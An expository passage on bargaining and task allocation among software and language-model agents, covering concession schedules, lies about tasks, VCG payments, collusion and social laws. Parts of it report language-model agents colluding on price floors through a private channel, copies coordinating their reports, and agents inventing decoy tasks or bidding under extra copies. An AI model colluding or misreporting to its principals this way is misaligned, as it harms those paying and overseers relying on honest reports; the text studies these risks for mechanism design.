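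These calculations fail if an agent would do any amount of work to achieve its goal. For that case, Zlotkin and Rosenschein measure utility by assuming that agents are *tidy*, meaning they clean up after themselves. Two tidy agents can reach an agreement whenever both goals can be achieved together.

### Deadlines and patience

In the postmen problem, bargaining takes no time. Ariel Rubinstein (1982) analysed agents that alternate offers while delay eats into their gains. If each round of delay multiplies the first proposer's gain by $\delta_1$ and the other agent's by $\delta_2$, the first proposer gets a share of

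$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

When both agents have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 53% of the total. If the first proposer is more impatient, with a factor of 0.4, and the other agent's stays at 0.9, the first proposer's share falls to 16%. With full information, the agents settle in the first round because both can work out what they would get by waiting.

Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin applied this approach to sharing tasks and resources in *Multiagent Negotiation under Time Constraints* (1995). They include cases where one agent gains from delay, such as when it is already using a resource that another agent is waiting for.

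An agent that doesn't know the other's utilities can follow a concession schedule. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings describe a schedule in which an agent has moved a fraction $(t/T)^{1/\beta}$ of the way to its limit by time $t$, where $T$ is the deadline. Halfway to the deadline, an agent with $\beta = 0.2$ has conceded 3% of the way, and one with $\beta = 5$ has conceded 87%. An agent can also base its concessions on how much of a resource remains, or imitate the other agent's concessions.

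### How language models bargain

An agent running on a language model usually has no concession formula and works out its offers from its instructions and the conversation so far. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared such agents with a theoretical benchmark in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The benchmark was a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers.

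The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in three tiers. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The results below come from models bargaining with copies of themselves.

| | Share of possible gain | Rounds to agreement | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
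| Benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | none |

The agents nearly always reached a deal, but slowly. After a penalty for delay set by the researchers, they achieved 66% of the possible gain, compared with 96% for the benchmark. One reason was that sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average. That is a reasonable guess for the average buyer, but 80 units suited buyers with high demand and 40 suited those with low demand.

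The agents had instructions to refuse loss-making deals. Most failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that didn't reason step by step before answering. A program that calculates each side's profit could catch these errors if it has reliable figures.

### Who gets the larger share

In theory, the more patient side gets most of the gain. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the models' splits favored the more patient side but were closer to even. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, it got 40%, compared with 13% in the theoretical benchmark. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71%, compared with 91% in the benchmark.

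Liang and Xu suggest that a principal can get a larger share by telling its agent to act more or less patient than the principal is. Patience accounts for 90% of the variation in shares that their four experimental factors explain, but those factors explain only about 15% of the total variation. Each agent also knew the other's patience level, so the result doesn't show that a private instruction to be patient would work as well.

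The split also varied by provider. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. As a seller against other flagships, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. Within a single provider's range, the stronger model did better. As sellers, GPT-5.2 conceded 35% to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini conceded 52% to GPT-5.2.

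Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained over the office messaging system without consulting them. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, each person's agent was randomly assigned to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

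The employees didn't notice the difference. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had each model once preferred the results Haiku got them. A person's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that their agent bargained well. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

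*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports results from more than 5,000 games and 30 models. More capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker agents. The gap in capability mattered less when agents bargained over treaties than when they divided items or a public budget. Allowing agents more reasoning did not reliably improve results.

### Bargaining styles

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 216 people. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Each group contained either only people or only one kind of agent. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours.

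With three colours of chip, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People usually offered about as many chips as they requested, while GPT-4o often offered more than it requested, sometimes at a loss to itself, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. Programs built for this game, which updated their estimates of the others' values after every response, achieved 74–80% across the versions of the game. These programs made greedy demands, which were often refused.

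GPT-4o's generosity did little harm in a group of equally generous agents, but a greedier opponent could exploit it. *LLM Rationalis?* found that four models instead opened near the limit of what the other side could accept and adapted less than people did. It also found no improvement with better models, but the larger comparisons of capability are stronger evidence. An agent's bargaining style evidently varies with the model and the game, so a designer can't assume it will be soft or tough.

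Making agents bargain with unfamiliar opponents can reveal their weaknesses. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) had nine versions of language models divide items with one another, with trained agents and with simple fixed strategies. They treated the choice of agent as a move in a larger game and looked for outcomes in which nobody would gain by switching agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein apply the same test of stability to the Zeuthen rule. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit, while a rigid, tough strategy exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced obvious mistakes.

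### Good deals that nobody proposes

Agents can also miss a good deal because it is never put to a vote. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play representatives of three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only plan to put to a vote, and a single no vote left every group with a fallback payoff.

In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three representatives. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The vote alone would make the second representative look like the obstacle, although it had requested a plan that was better than the fallback for all three.

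The model in these games was Qwen3-Next-80B. Only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that helped every group. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, which is still no better than chance, since two of the four plans in each game helped everyone. Across both conditions, however, the voters passed all 37 offers that helped every group, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83.

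A veto protects each group but doesn't help it find a deal. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, when the groups' interests conflicted, majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 came at one group's expense. Unanimous voting passed only 2 offers, both of which helped everyone.

When the payoffs are known, ordinary software could restrict offers to the negotiation set, which the proposer failed to do. This would have excluded the plan worth 77, 33 and 71, because that plan left one group below its fallback. Maximizing the Nash product would then have selected the plan that the second representative requested. Ali didn't test such a filter.

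### From goods to tasks

Most of these experiments divide goods or money. Ali's experiments come closer to dividing work, because the representatives choose between joint plans. Checking every offer against the fallback should therefore apply to dividing work too, and so should the concern that a stronger model will get better terms. The shares that particular providers' models got as buyers or sellers probably don't apply, since two agents dividing a list of tasks have no such roles.

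Tasks are also harder to value than the chips in Qian and colleagues' game, where each colour had a fixed value per chip. How much work a task adds depends on what else the agent is doing, as with the postman's extra letter. Models that miscalculated the profit on a single contract could easily make worse mistakes with tasks, and a program that checks their deals would need good estimates of that work. GPT-4o also committed its chips early and then couldn't take better trades. An agent that fills its schedule with the first tasks on offer faces the same problem.

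The conflict deal may differ most of all. A seller who fails to agree keeps the goods, but when agents share a workspace, one may overwrite the other's work. Suppose that, in the example with three deals, a breakdown would leave A 10 worse off than before. Measured from this lower baseline, A's utilities become 20, 17 and 13, while B's stay at 2, 6 and 9. The products are now 40, 102 and 117, so the Zeuthen rule leads to the last deal, which is A's least favourite. B gets better terms only because it can do damage, which gives its designer a reason to build an agent that threatens to interfere. Setting limits on what each agent can change, before the bargaining starts, would remove that advantage.

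## Getting agents to report tasks and costs truthfully

The Zeuthen rule and the Nash product work only if each agent knows the other's tasks. More often, each agent has to declare its own tasks, and nobody else can check the declaration. A designer who wants the best result for one principal may then build an agent that lies.

### A letter left off the list

Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked through such a case in their 1989 paper on the postmen. The two postmen, here called Ana and Ben, deliver along a circular road 8 units long that starts and ends at the post office. Ana has one letter for a house 1 unit along the road and another for a house 3 units away in the other direction. Ben has one letter, for the house on the far side, 4 units away. Working alone, each would walk 8 units.

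If both agents are honest, one of them can carry every letter around the circle, and they toss a coin to decide who. Each then expects to walk 4 units instead of 8, a utility of 4.

Suppose Ana hides the letter for the nearby house. Her declared list takes only 6 units, so she can plausibly refuse any deal that sends her to Ben's house, which would take 8. If the postmen can only offer fixed divisions of the letters, the only acceptable deal left is for Ben to take both declared letters. Ana walks 2 units to deliver the hidden one, and her utility rises to 6, while Ben's falls from 4 to 0. The lie also makes them walk 10 units in total when 8 would have been enough.

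The same lie leaves Ana worse off if the postmen bargain over lotteries, the mixed deals described earlier. By the declared lists, they would walk 6 and 8 units separately, and one person could do everything in 8, for an apparent saving of 6, or 3 each. To give Ana her 3, the deal has her walk the whole circle with probability 3/8. Otherwise, she still has to walk 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. Her expected walk is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units, so her utility is 3.75, slightly less than if she had been honest.

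### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

Ana's letter is a *hidden task*, a real job that an agent leaves off its list. An agent can also invent jobs. An invented job is a *phantom task* if the agent could not produce it if someone asked to see it, and a *decoy task* if the agent could, for example by quickly writing a real letter.

An agent can gain by inventing a phantom task when deals are fixed divisions of the tasks. In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 paper, two postmen, Ana and Ben, both have letters for the same two houses, which are on separate roads. The round trip is 2 units to one house and 4 to the other. If both are honest, they take one house each and decide at random who goes where, so each expects to save 3 of the 6 units. Suppose Ana claims to have another letter for a place far beyond the nearer house, 8 units there and back. Ben won't go there, since that trip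 is longer than his whole round. Ana therefore gets the road with the nearer house, delivers there and turns back. She saves 4 units and Ben saves 2.

Inventing a letter is risky for Ana if a lottery might send Ben out with all the letters, because he would ask her for the one that doesn't exist. A large enough penalty for discovered lies then removes her incentive to invent one, but it doesn't deter decoys.

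The mailbox from the earlier example, which adds nothing to a postman's own round of 6 units but adds 2 units to a longer round, shows how a decoy works. Ana has the round of 6, and Ben has two addresses that would take him 4. One person can do everything in 7, so honest postmen save 3 units in total, or 1.5 each. If Ana invents a letter for that mailbox, her declared cost stays at 6, but the cost of doing everything appears to be 9, so the apparent saving shrinks to 1. The resulting lottery gives Ana the full round with probability 11/18, and when she does it, she skips the invented letter and walks only 7 units. Her true utility is 1.72 and Ben's is 0.5, instead of the 1.5 each would get if both were honest.

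Ana doesn't need to know Ben's addresses to attempt this. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that if costs are subadditive and one agent does everything, an agent whose own tasks cost more than the other's can construct a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it. This should worry anyone who runs language-model agents, since they can produce a plausible extra job, such as another report or test, with almost no effort.

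### Which lies can pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked out which lies can benefit an agent under each class of cost function described earlier. The table lists a lie if it helps the liar in at least one set of tasks.

| Costs | Fixed divisions | Any lottery | All-or-nothing lotteries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden, decoy; phantom if unpunished | decoy; phantom if unpunished |
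| Concave | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden | none |
| Modular | hidden | hidden | none |

The middle column corrects the 1989 paper's conjecture that lotteries of any kind would make undetectable lies unprofitable. In the counterexample, six houses stand on separate roads, each 2 units there and back. Two postmen each have letters for five of the houses, four of which they have in common. If both are honest, each gets a utility of 4. If Ana hides her letter for one of the shared houses, they may agree on a lottery between a short round of two houses, including that one, and a long round of the other four. Ana gets the short round three times out of four and delivers her hidden letter during it. Her expected utility is 4.5, compared with 3.83 under an all-or-nothing lottery.

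If each child counts as a task, the costs of the school run are concave, so Ruth and Sam's agents would have no reason to lie if they agreed in advance that one parent would drive everyone. That parent would occasionally have to drive for 90 minutes in the morning. The results cover only two agents and assume that both keep their promises.

### Payments that make honesty the best policy

In the postmen example, both agents know the map, and only their lists of letters are private. In the earlier cost table, everyone can see the two tasks, but the costs to A, B and C are private. If money can change hands, the standard way to get truthful reports is to use *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments*.

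With a single task, the lowest bidder does the work and receives the second-lowest bid. For task 1 alone, A would bid 2 and receive 3. A's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so A would gain nothing by bidding 2.50 and would lose the job by bidding above 3.

For several tasks, the rule chooses the allocation with the lowest total reported cost, $C$. It then pays agent $i$

$$p_i = C_{-i} - (C - c_i),$$

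where $c_i$ is the agent's own reported cost in that allocation and $C_{-i}$ is the lowest total that the group could have managed without it. The part in brackets is what the other agents spend. Each agent thus receives the amount that its presence saves the rest.

In the cost table, A's costs for the two tasks are 2 and 3, B's are 3 and 9, and C's are 6 and 7. Each agent can do only one task.

| Agent | Does | Lowest total without it | Others' cost | Payment | Own cost | Profit |
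|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | task 2 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| B | task 1 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | nothing | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B reports 5 for task 1 to try to earn more, the allocation still has the lowest total, and B still receives 9 − 3 = 6. If it reports 7, another allocation becomes cheaper, and B loses the job and its profit of 3. Underbidding can also hurt B. If it reports 1 for task 2, it wins a job that costs it 9 and pays 7.

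Without payments, A could gain by reporting 7 for task 2, because that report got it the easier task 1. Under VCG payments, if A tells the same lie, it receives 10 − 7 = 3 for work that costs it 2, so its profit falls from 4 to 1.

An agent can't increase its profit by misreporting its costs, whatever the other agents report. Its profit is its payment minus its true cost. This equals $C_{-i}$ minus the total cost of the chosen allocation, with the agent's own part counted at its true cost. The agent can't influence $C_{-i}$, which doesn't depend on its report, so it can gain only by lowering the total. The rule already minimizes that total when the agent tells the truth. Levin (2009) puts the result another way in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*: what an agent gains by reporting truthfully equals what the whole group gains from the report.

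The argument depends on finding the cheapest allocation. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, note that a faster, approximate method usually gives agents a reason to misreport their costs. Using the costs in the table, suppose the manager announces task 1 first, gives each task to the lowest available bidder, and calculates payments by the same formula. If everyone is honest, A gets task 1, receives 10 − 7 = 3 and makes a profit of 1. If A instead reports 4 for task 1, it loses that task to B, wins task 2, receives 10 − 3 = 7 and makes a profit of 4. A manager may still have to approximate when there are many bundles of tasks to compare.

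### Who pays for honesty

The manager pays 13 for work that costs 6. The other 7 goes to A and B for revealing their costs, and a designer who already knew those costs would not have to pay it. This premium depends on how good the alternatives are. If C left, nobody could replace A, because B can do only one task. The formula would then have no total to use for $C_{-i}$, and A could demand any price. Nisan and Ronen face the same problem in a network where each link has a different owner and a message needs the cheapest route. They assume that a route always remains if any one link is removed.

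A manager who badly wants the tasks done may accept a bill of 13. Peers dividing their own work have no manager, so any payment to one must come from the others, and the payments can't always be made to balance. Levin gives an example in which two bidders compete for an item worth 1 or 3 to the first and 2 or 4 to the second. Under VCG payments, the winner pays the value that the loser misses out on, and each bidder also pays or receives an adjustment that depends only on the other's report. A balanced budget requires these amounts to add up to zero in every case.

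- If the values are 1 and 2, the winner pays 1. If they are 3 and 4, the winner pays 3. The adjustments in these two cases must therefore add up to −4.
- If the values are 1 and 4, the winner pays 1. If they are 3 and 2, the winner pays 2. The adjustments must therefore add up to −3.

But both pairs of cases contain the same four adjustments, since each bidder reports each of its two values once in each pair, so the adjustments can't add up to −4 in one pair and −3 in the other.

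The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in general that if agents may value the outcomes in any way, no mechanism can always choose the best outcome, make honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the others do, and balance its budget. Requiring only that honesty be the best strategy on average doesn't always solve the problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who don't know each other's valuations and can each walk away. They showed that even under this weaker requirement, no mechanism can complete every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy, unless a sale is certain from the start to be worthwhile.

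A designer therefore has to give something up. One option is to let the surplus leave the group. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe an earlier voting system for agents, based on the Clarke tax, in which the agents pay taxes that nobody receives. Returning the money in proportion to what each agent paid would remove the incentive to be truthful. The designer can also bring in someone with no private information, such as a manager whose valuation everybody knows, to cover any shortfall and keep any surplus. Lotteries over the work avoid payments, but they guarantee honesty only in the narrower cases in the table of lies.

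### When the aim is to finish early

The VCG mechanism minimises total cost, but a manager with a deadline may care more about when the last task is finished. Suppose three agents must divide three equal tasks. A would need 59 minutes for each task, and B and C would each need 60. Total working time is lowest if A does all three tasks, but A would then finish after 177 minutes. If each agent did one task at the same time, all three would be finished after 60 minutes.

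Nisan and Ronen centred their paper on this problem. Each of $n$ agents has its own private time for each task, and the aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last agent finishes. They showed that giving each task to the fastest agent, and paying it the second-fastest agent's time, is truthful. In the worst case, though, the makespan is $n$ times the best possible, and the example with 59 minutes comes close to this for $n = 3$. They proved that no truthful mechanism without randomness can guarantee a factor below 2, and conjectured that none can guarantee a factor below $n$.

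For two decades, researchers raised the lower bound only slightly, to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and then 3. A later result gave a bound that grows with the square root of $n$. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) then proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*.

Their proof uses the fact that a truthful mechanism must leave an agent with the same tasks if it reports shorter times for those tasks and longer times for the others. They consider cases where one central agent shares a single task with each of the $n - 1$ other agents, who would each need about time $z$ to do it. They show that for any truthful mechanism there is a case where the central agent gets every shared task, which takes it about $(n-1)z$ in total. One further task of length $z$, which only the central agent can sensibly do, brings its load to $nz$. If the others had done their shared tasks, everything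 would have been finished in time $z$.

The result holds even if the mechanism has unlimited computing time, so faster computers won't help. But it covers only the worst case, and there are several ways around it. Christodoulou and colleagues report that a randomised mechanism by Lu and Yu, under which agents never gain on average by lying, guarantees a factor of $(n+5)/2$, which for 20 agents is 12.5 instead of 20. If each task can take only one of two known times, "low" or "high", Lavi and Swamy's mechanism guarantees a factor of 2 without randomness.

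The most useful workaround for software agents is probably what Nisan and Ronen call *verification*, in which the mechanism observes how long the work took before it pays. They show that a truthful mechanism can then achieve the best makespan, although calculating the allocation may take impractically long. A provider that meters tokens already has a record of what each agent used, and few employers of human contractors could keep a comparable record.

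### Agents that don't know their own costs

Levin lists the assumptions behind VCG payments: each participant knows its own values, cares only about the final outcome and the money, values money at a constant rate, and can make payments of any size. Even honest agents running on language models may not know how much they value each outcome.

Suppose A sincerely reports a cost of 3 for task 2, but the task actually costs it 8. A receives 7 and loses 1. The group also loses, because the true total is 11 and another allocation would have cost 9. The Agora auction corrects overconfident bids using past results, which should reduce such errors. But if a manager uses past reports to adjust bids, each report also affects later auctions, and the proof that honesty is the best strategy covers only a single auction. Corrections based on metered work rather than earlier bids would be harder to manipulate.

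It is also unclear why a language model should care about the payment. Money matters to the principal, and the agent will pursue it only as far as its instructions or training lead it to. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, deal with this by making VCG payments part of the training reward. Their system, DALA, doesn't allocate tasks. It allocates turns to speak among agents that are solving a problem together:

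1. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much the message would help the team.
2. The system compares that prediction with those for the other drafts and divides the result by the message's length. This gives the agent's bid, or zero if the result is negative.
3. An auctioneer chooses the set of messages with the highest total bids that fits within a token limit.
4. Each winner's reward falls in proportion to its VCG payment, which is the value that the other agents lose because it spoke.

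Depending on its score, an agent sends a full message, a summary or a few keywords, or stays silent. Fan and colleagues report that DALA scored 84.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 91.2% on HumanEval, a programming test. DALA used 6.25 million tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while they report that earlier methods used tens of millions.

These results provide little evidence about honesty between rivals. DALA's agents share a reward for the team's progress, so they have less reason to exaggerate than agents with separate principals would. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to DALA's auction, which maximises the total of the bids. Those bids measure value per token, so a short message can beat a longer one that would help the team more. The payments may still be a good training signal for brevity.

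### Copies that lie together

The proof of truthfulness applies when one agent changes its report and the others don't. But copies of the same model, given similar instructions, may all change their reports at once. If A, B and C each double every cost they report, the allocation stays the same but the bill rises from 13 to 26, even though none of them could have gained by doubling its report alone.

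Anthropic found this kind of parallel behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. The agents could talk to one another, and they settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their own overall rewards. If agents bidding for work all exaggerated their costs, this would instead hurt whoever pays them. Copies may also make the same honest mistakes, and a manager that compares their bids would then be reassured when they agree on a wrong number.

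### Collusion

Agents can also deliberately coordinate their reports, as the three to eight sellers did in Anthropic's pricing experiments of August 2026. The experiments used a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Every seller had the same wholesale cost of 10, so in theory they would undercut one another until almost no profit was left.

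The agents' agreement on price floors began in the first round, when one agent wrote in their private channel that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. The agents that matched prices through the public listings board didn't need messages. A seller that can see every price can match a cut immediately, so rivals that expect this have little reason to lower their prices.

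The runs with a private channel give clearer evidence of collusion because the agents stated what they were doing. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, since perfect competition would also produce them, at about 10. Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion but gives no figures showing how far above cost they settled or whether eight sellers found it harder to collude than three.

Bidders for tasks are in much the same position as these sellers, and VCG payments don't stop them from colluding. In the cost table, C earns nothing, so it risks nothing by raising its report for task 2 from 7 to 20. This raises the lowest total without A from 10 to 15, which raises A's payment from 7 to 12. A can share the extra 5 with C.

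Levin shows that bidders who ought to lose can collude to win. Suppose one buyer would pay 10 for a pair of items, and two others would pay 2 each for one item. The first buyer should get both. But if the other two each bid 9, they win and pay only 1 each, because each one's presence appears to reduce the total value to the others by only 1. A single bidder can do the same under two names. In Levin's example, someone who values the pair at 9 enters as two bidders, each offering 9 for one item, and gets both for 2. A software agent may be able to bid under a second name just by starting another copy of itself, so a manager should check which principal is behind each bid.

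Keeping bids sealed and unpublished afterwards would remove the signal the sellers used, though agents running on the same model might still guess one another's bids. A price ceiling limits the damage when secrecy fails. Suppose the manager could do either task itself at a cost of 8 and includes that option whenever it calculates a total. Payments under honest reports stay at 7 and 6, but if C raises its report to 20, A receives 8 instead of 12. The manager has to set the ceiling from its own costs or an outside price, because a ceiling based on past bids would rise with them.

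## Setting boundaries so that parallel work does not collide

Even after tasks are allocated, agents can damage one another's work while doing their own. The two agents that rewrite the same line of sorting code clash even though each has a clear task and neither has lied about it. A designer can prevent many such clashes by limiting in advance what each agent may do.

### Social laws

A *social law* is a rule, fixed in advance, that forbids some actions so that agents do not collide. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) places such laws between two extremes. At one extreme, a single programmer dictates every robot's moves. This would not have worked for a Stanford project that planned to put about 100 robots in a building, each programmed by a different member of the department. At the other, everyone programs their robots freely, and the robots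 negotiate or call a supervisor whenever they get in each other's way. With many robots, they could have to negotiate at every step. A social law that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without any need for messages.

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, gives an exact definition for two agents. Suppose agent 1 can choose any strategy in a set $S$ and agent 2 any strategy in a set $T$, and a law narrows these sets to $\bar S$ and $\bar T$. The law is *useful* at level $t$ if each agent has a permitted strategy that guarantees it a payoff of at least $t$, whatever the other agent does within the law. In symbols, some $s$ in $\bar S$ and some $r$ in $\bar T$ must satisfy

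$$\min_{r' \in \bar T} u_1(s, r') \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{s' \in \bar S} u_2(s', r) \ge t.$$

A law against all movement would prevent every collision, but it isn't useful because no robot would reach its destination.

Shoham and Tennenholtz design two traffic laws for robots on a square grid, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. A robot can move one place at a time, and robots collide if they occupy the same place. Robots receive new destinations at random times.

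The simpler law requires all the robots to keep moving along one fixed loop that snakes through the whole grid. They never collide, even if they can't sense one another, because they all move in the same direction at the same speed. But they can't choose their routes, so on a 10 × 10 grid, a robot has to make 99 moves to reach the place just behind it.

The more flexible law requires robots that can sense others one place away. It works as follows:

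1. For $m$ robots, one-way roads divide the grid into blocks that are $2m$ places wide. Neighbouring roads run in opposite directions.
2. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
3. A robot leaves the roads when it reaches the block that contains its destination. A more complex rule then lets it reach any place in the block.

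A robot on the roads has to wait only a few times for any one other robot. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, their routes can be close to the shortest possible. Simpler rules can leave robots stuck. For example, if the only rule were to give way to the right, four robots that reached a crossing together would all wait for one another.

### Finding a law that agents will obey

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these laws by hand for one environment. They proved that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They also identified conditions under which a fast method exists.

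When an environment has several useful social laws, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, suggest choosing one that constrains the agents as little as possible. An agent whose goals or abilities change then has the most freedom to adapt without interfering with the others.

A useful law works only if agents follow it, and agents with different designers may have reason to break it. A robot gains nothing by driving on the left when the others keep right, but an agent that skips a required test before adding its code to a shared program saves time and leaves the others to deal with any mistakes.

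Tennenholtz therefore looks for *stable* laws. The definition assumes cautious agents, which judge each strategy by its worst outcome. A useful law is stable if, when the other agent obeys it, an agent cannot guarantee itself a higher payoff by breaking the law, and every permitted strategy guarantees that agent the same payoff.

For example, suppose two shops' agents can each advertise on a shared noticeboard on Monday, Tuesday or both days. Suppose also that the first shop benefits from appearing beside its rival, while the second benefits from having a day to itself.

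| Choice of days | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| One day each, the same day | 3 | 2 |
| One day each, different days | 2 | 3 |
| First shop takes both days, second takes one | 1 | 0 |
| First shop takes one day, second takes both | 0 | 1 |
| Both shops take both days | 0 | 0 |

Without a law, neither shop can guarantee itself more than 0. A law that limits each shop to one day, but lets it choose which day, guarantees both at least 2. The law is stable because a shop that breaks it by taking both days gets only 1.

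A stricter rule that also fixes the days would not be stable. If it put both shops on Monday, the second would gain by moving to Tuesday. If it gave them different days, the first would gain by moving to its rival's day. Tennenholtz shows that some encounters have a stable law even though no fixed pair of actions is stable. Other encounters have no stable law. For example, if taking both days brought 4 instead of 1, each shop would gain by breaking the law, and no stable law could guarantee both shops 2.

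In software, designers can also make the forbidden action impossible. An agent without permission to write to a file can't change it, whatever its incentives.

### Textual and semantic conflicts

Shared code is the best-measured case, because tests can show whether the combined work still does what each principal asked for. Agents usually edit separate copies of the code, and a program then *merges* their changes.

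A *textual conflict* occurs when two changes alter the same lines in different ways. The merging program detects the conflict and flags it to be resolved. In a *semantic conflict*, each change works alone and the two merge without an error, but the combination fails.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes the program faster by having it keep a copy of each price it looks up. The agent also changes the existing update function to discard the copy of any price it changes. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. After the merge, a bulk update cuts a price from 100 to 80, but the program still shows the old copy, 100.

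To count such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on the combination. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of tests that the two changes fail alone, and $F_{12}$ is the set that the combination fails, the measure is

$$\Delta = |F_{12} \setminus (F_1 \cup F_2)|,$$

the number of tests that fail only when the changes are together. At first, they had tested each change alone only on its own task. If a change broke the other task's tests by itself, this showed up only after the merge and looked like interference.

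They corrected this and gave agents 417 pairs of tasks from past changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Only one of 834 runs showed interference. But developers had already reviewed and accepted the original changes, and may have removed any incompatibility. The researchers had also excluded pairs whose original changes conflicted textually, which made up about 36% of the candidates in one representative batch.

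They therefore designed tasks to produce conflicts. In each task, one change renamed a Django function, added a required input or altered its return type, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 97% of 108 runs. When the agent received an accurate description of the finished change, 82% of runs succeeded. Neither the 97% nor the one in 834 measures how often semantic conflicts occur in unreviewed parallel work.

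### How much parallel agents lose

The test set built by Mediratta and colleagues covers both kinds of conflict. The 85 contradictory pairs, like the two sorting requests, usually conflict textually. The other 70 pairs are *complementary*: each request is useful on its own, but the two pieces of code have to fit together. They would not fit if, for instance, one agent wrote a lookup function that returns a list and the other wrote code that expects a dictionary.

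The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. It also shows token use relative to one agent doing both jobs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
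| Parallel, each told that the other exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, with free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messaging and the other's full request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |

Working in parallel lowers the success rate by 29 percentage points for complementary pairs of requests and by 46 for contradictory pairs. Contradictory requests are harder to reconcile afterwards because someone has to redesign the same code to serve both purposes. In 58% of the contradictory failures, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of combining the two worked, and nearly all of these cases had a textual conflict. More than half of the complementary failures merged cleanly but had mismatched names, inputs or data formats.

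Messaging helped little, partly because agents were slow to read their messages. Most sent messages before they began editing, and they usually discussed the right piece of code. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% before their first edit. Some runs failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct joint design, for example because each left the merging to the other. Taking turns recovered most of the loss on contradictory pairs with almost no extra overhead, because the second agent could see the first one's code. The second agent still overwrote that code in 23% of hand-offs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made this worse, apparently because they treated another agent's work as a failed attempt at their own task.

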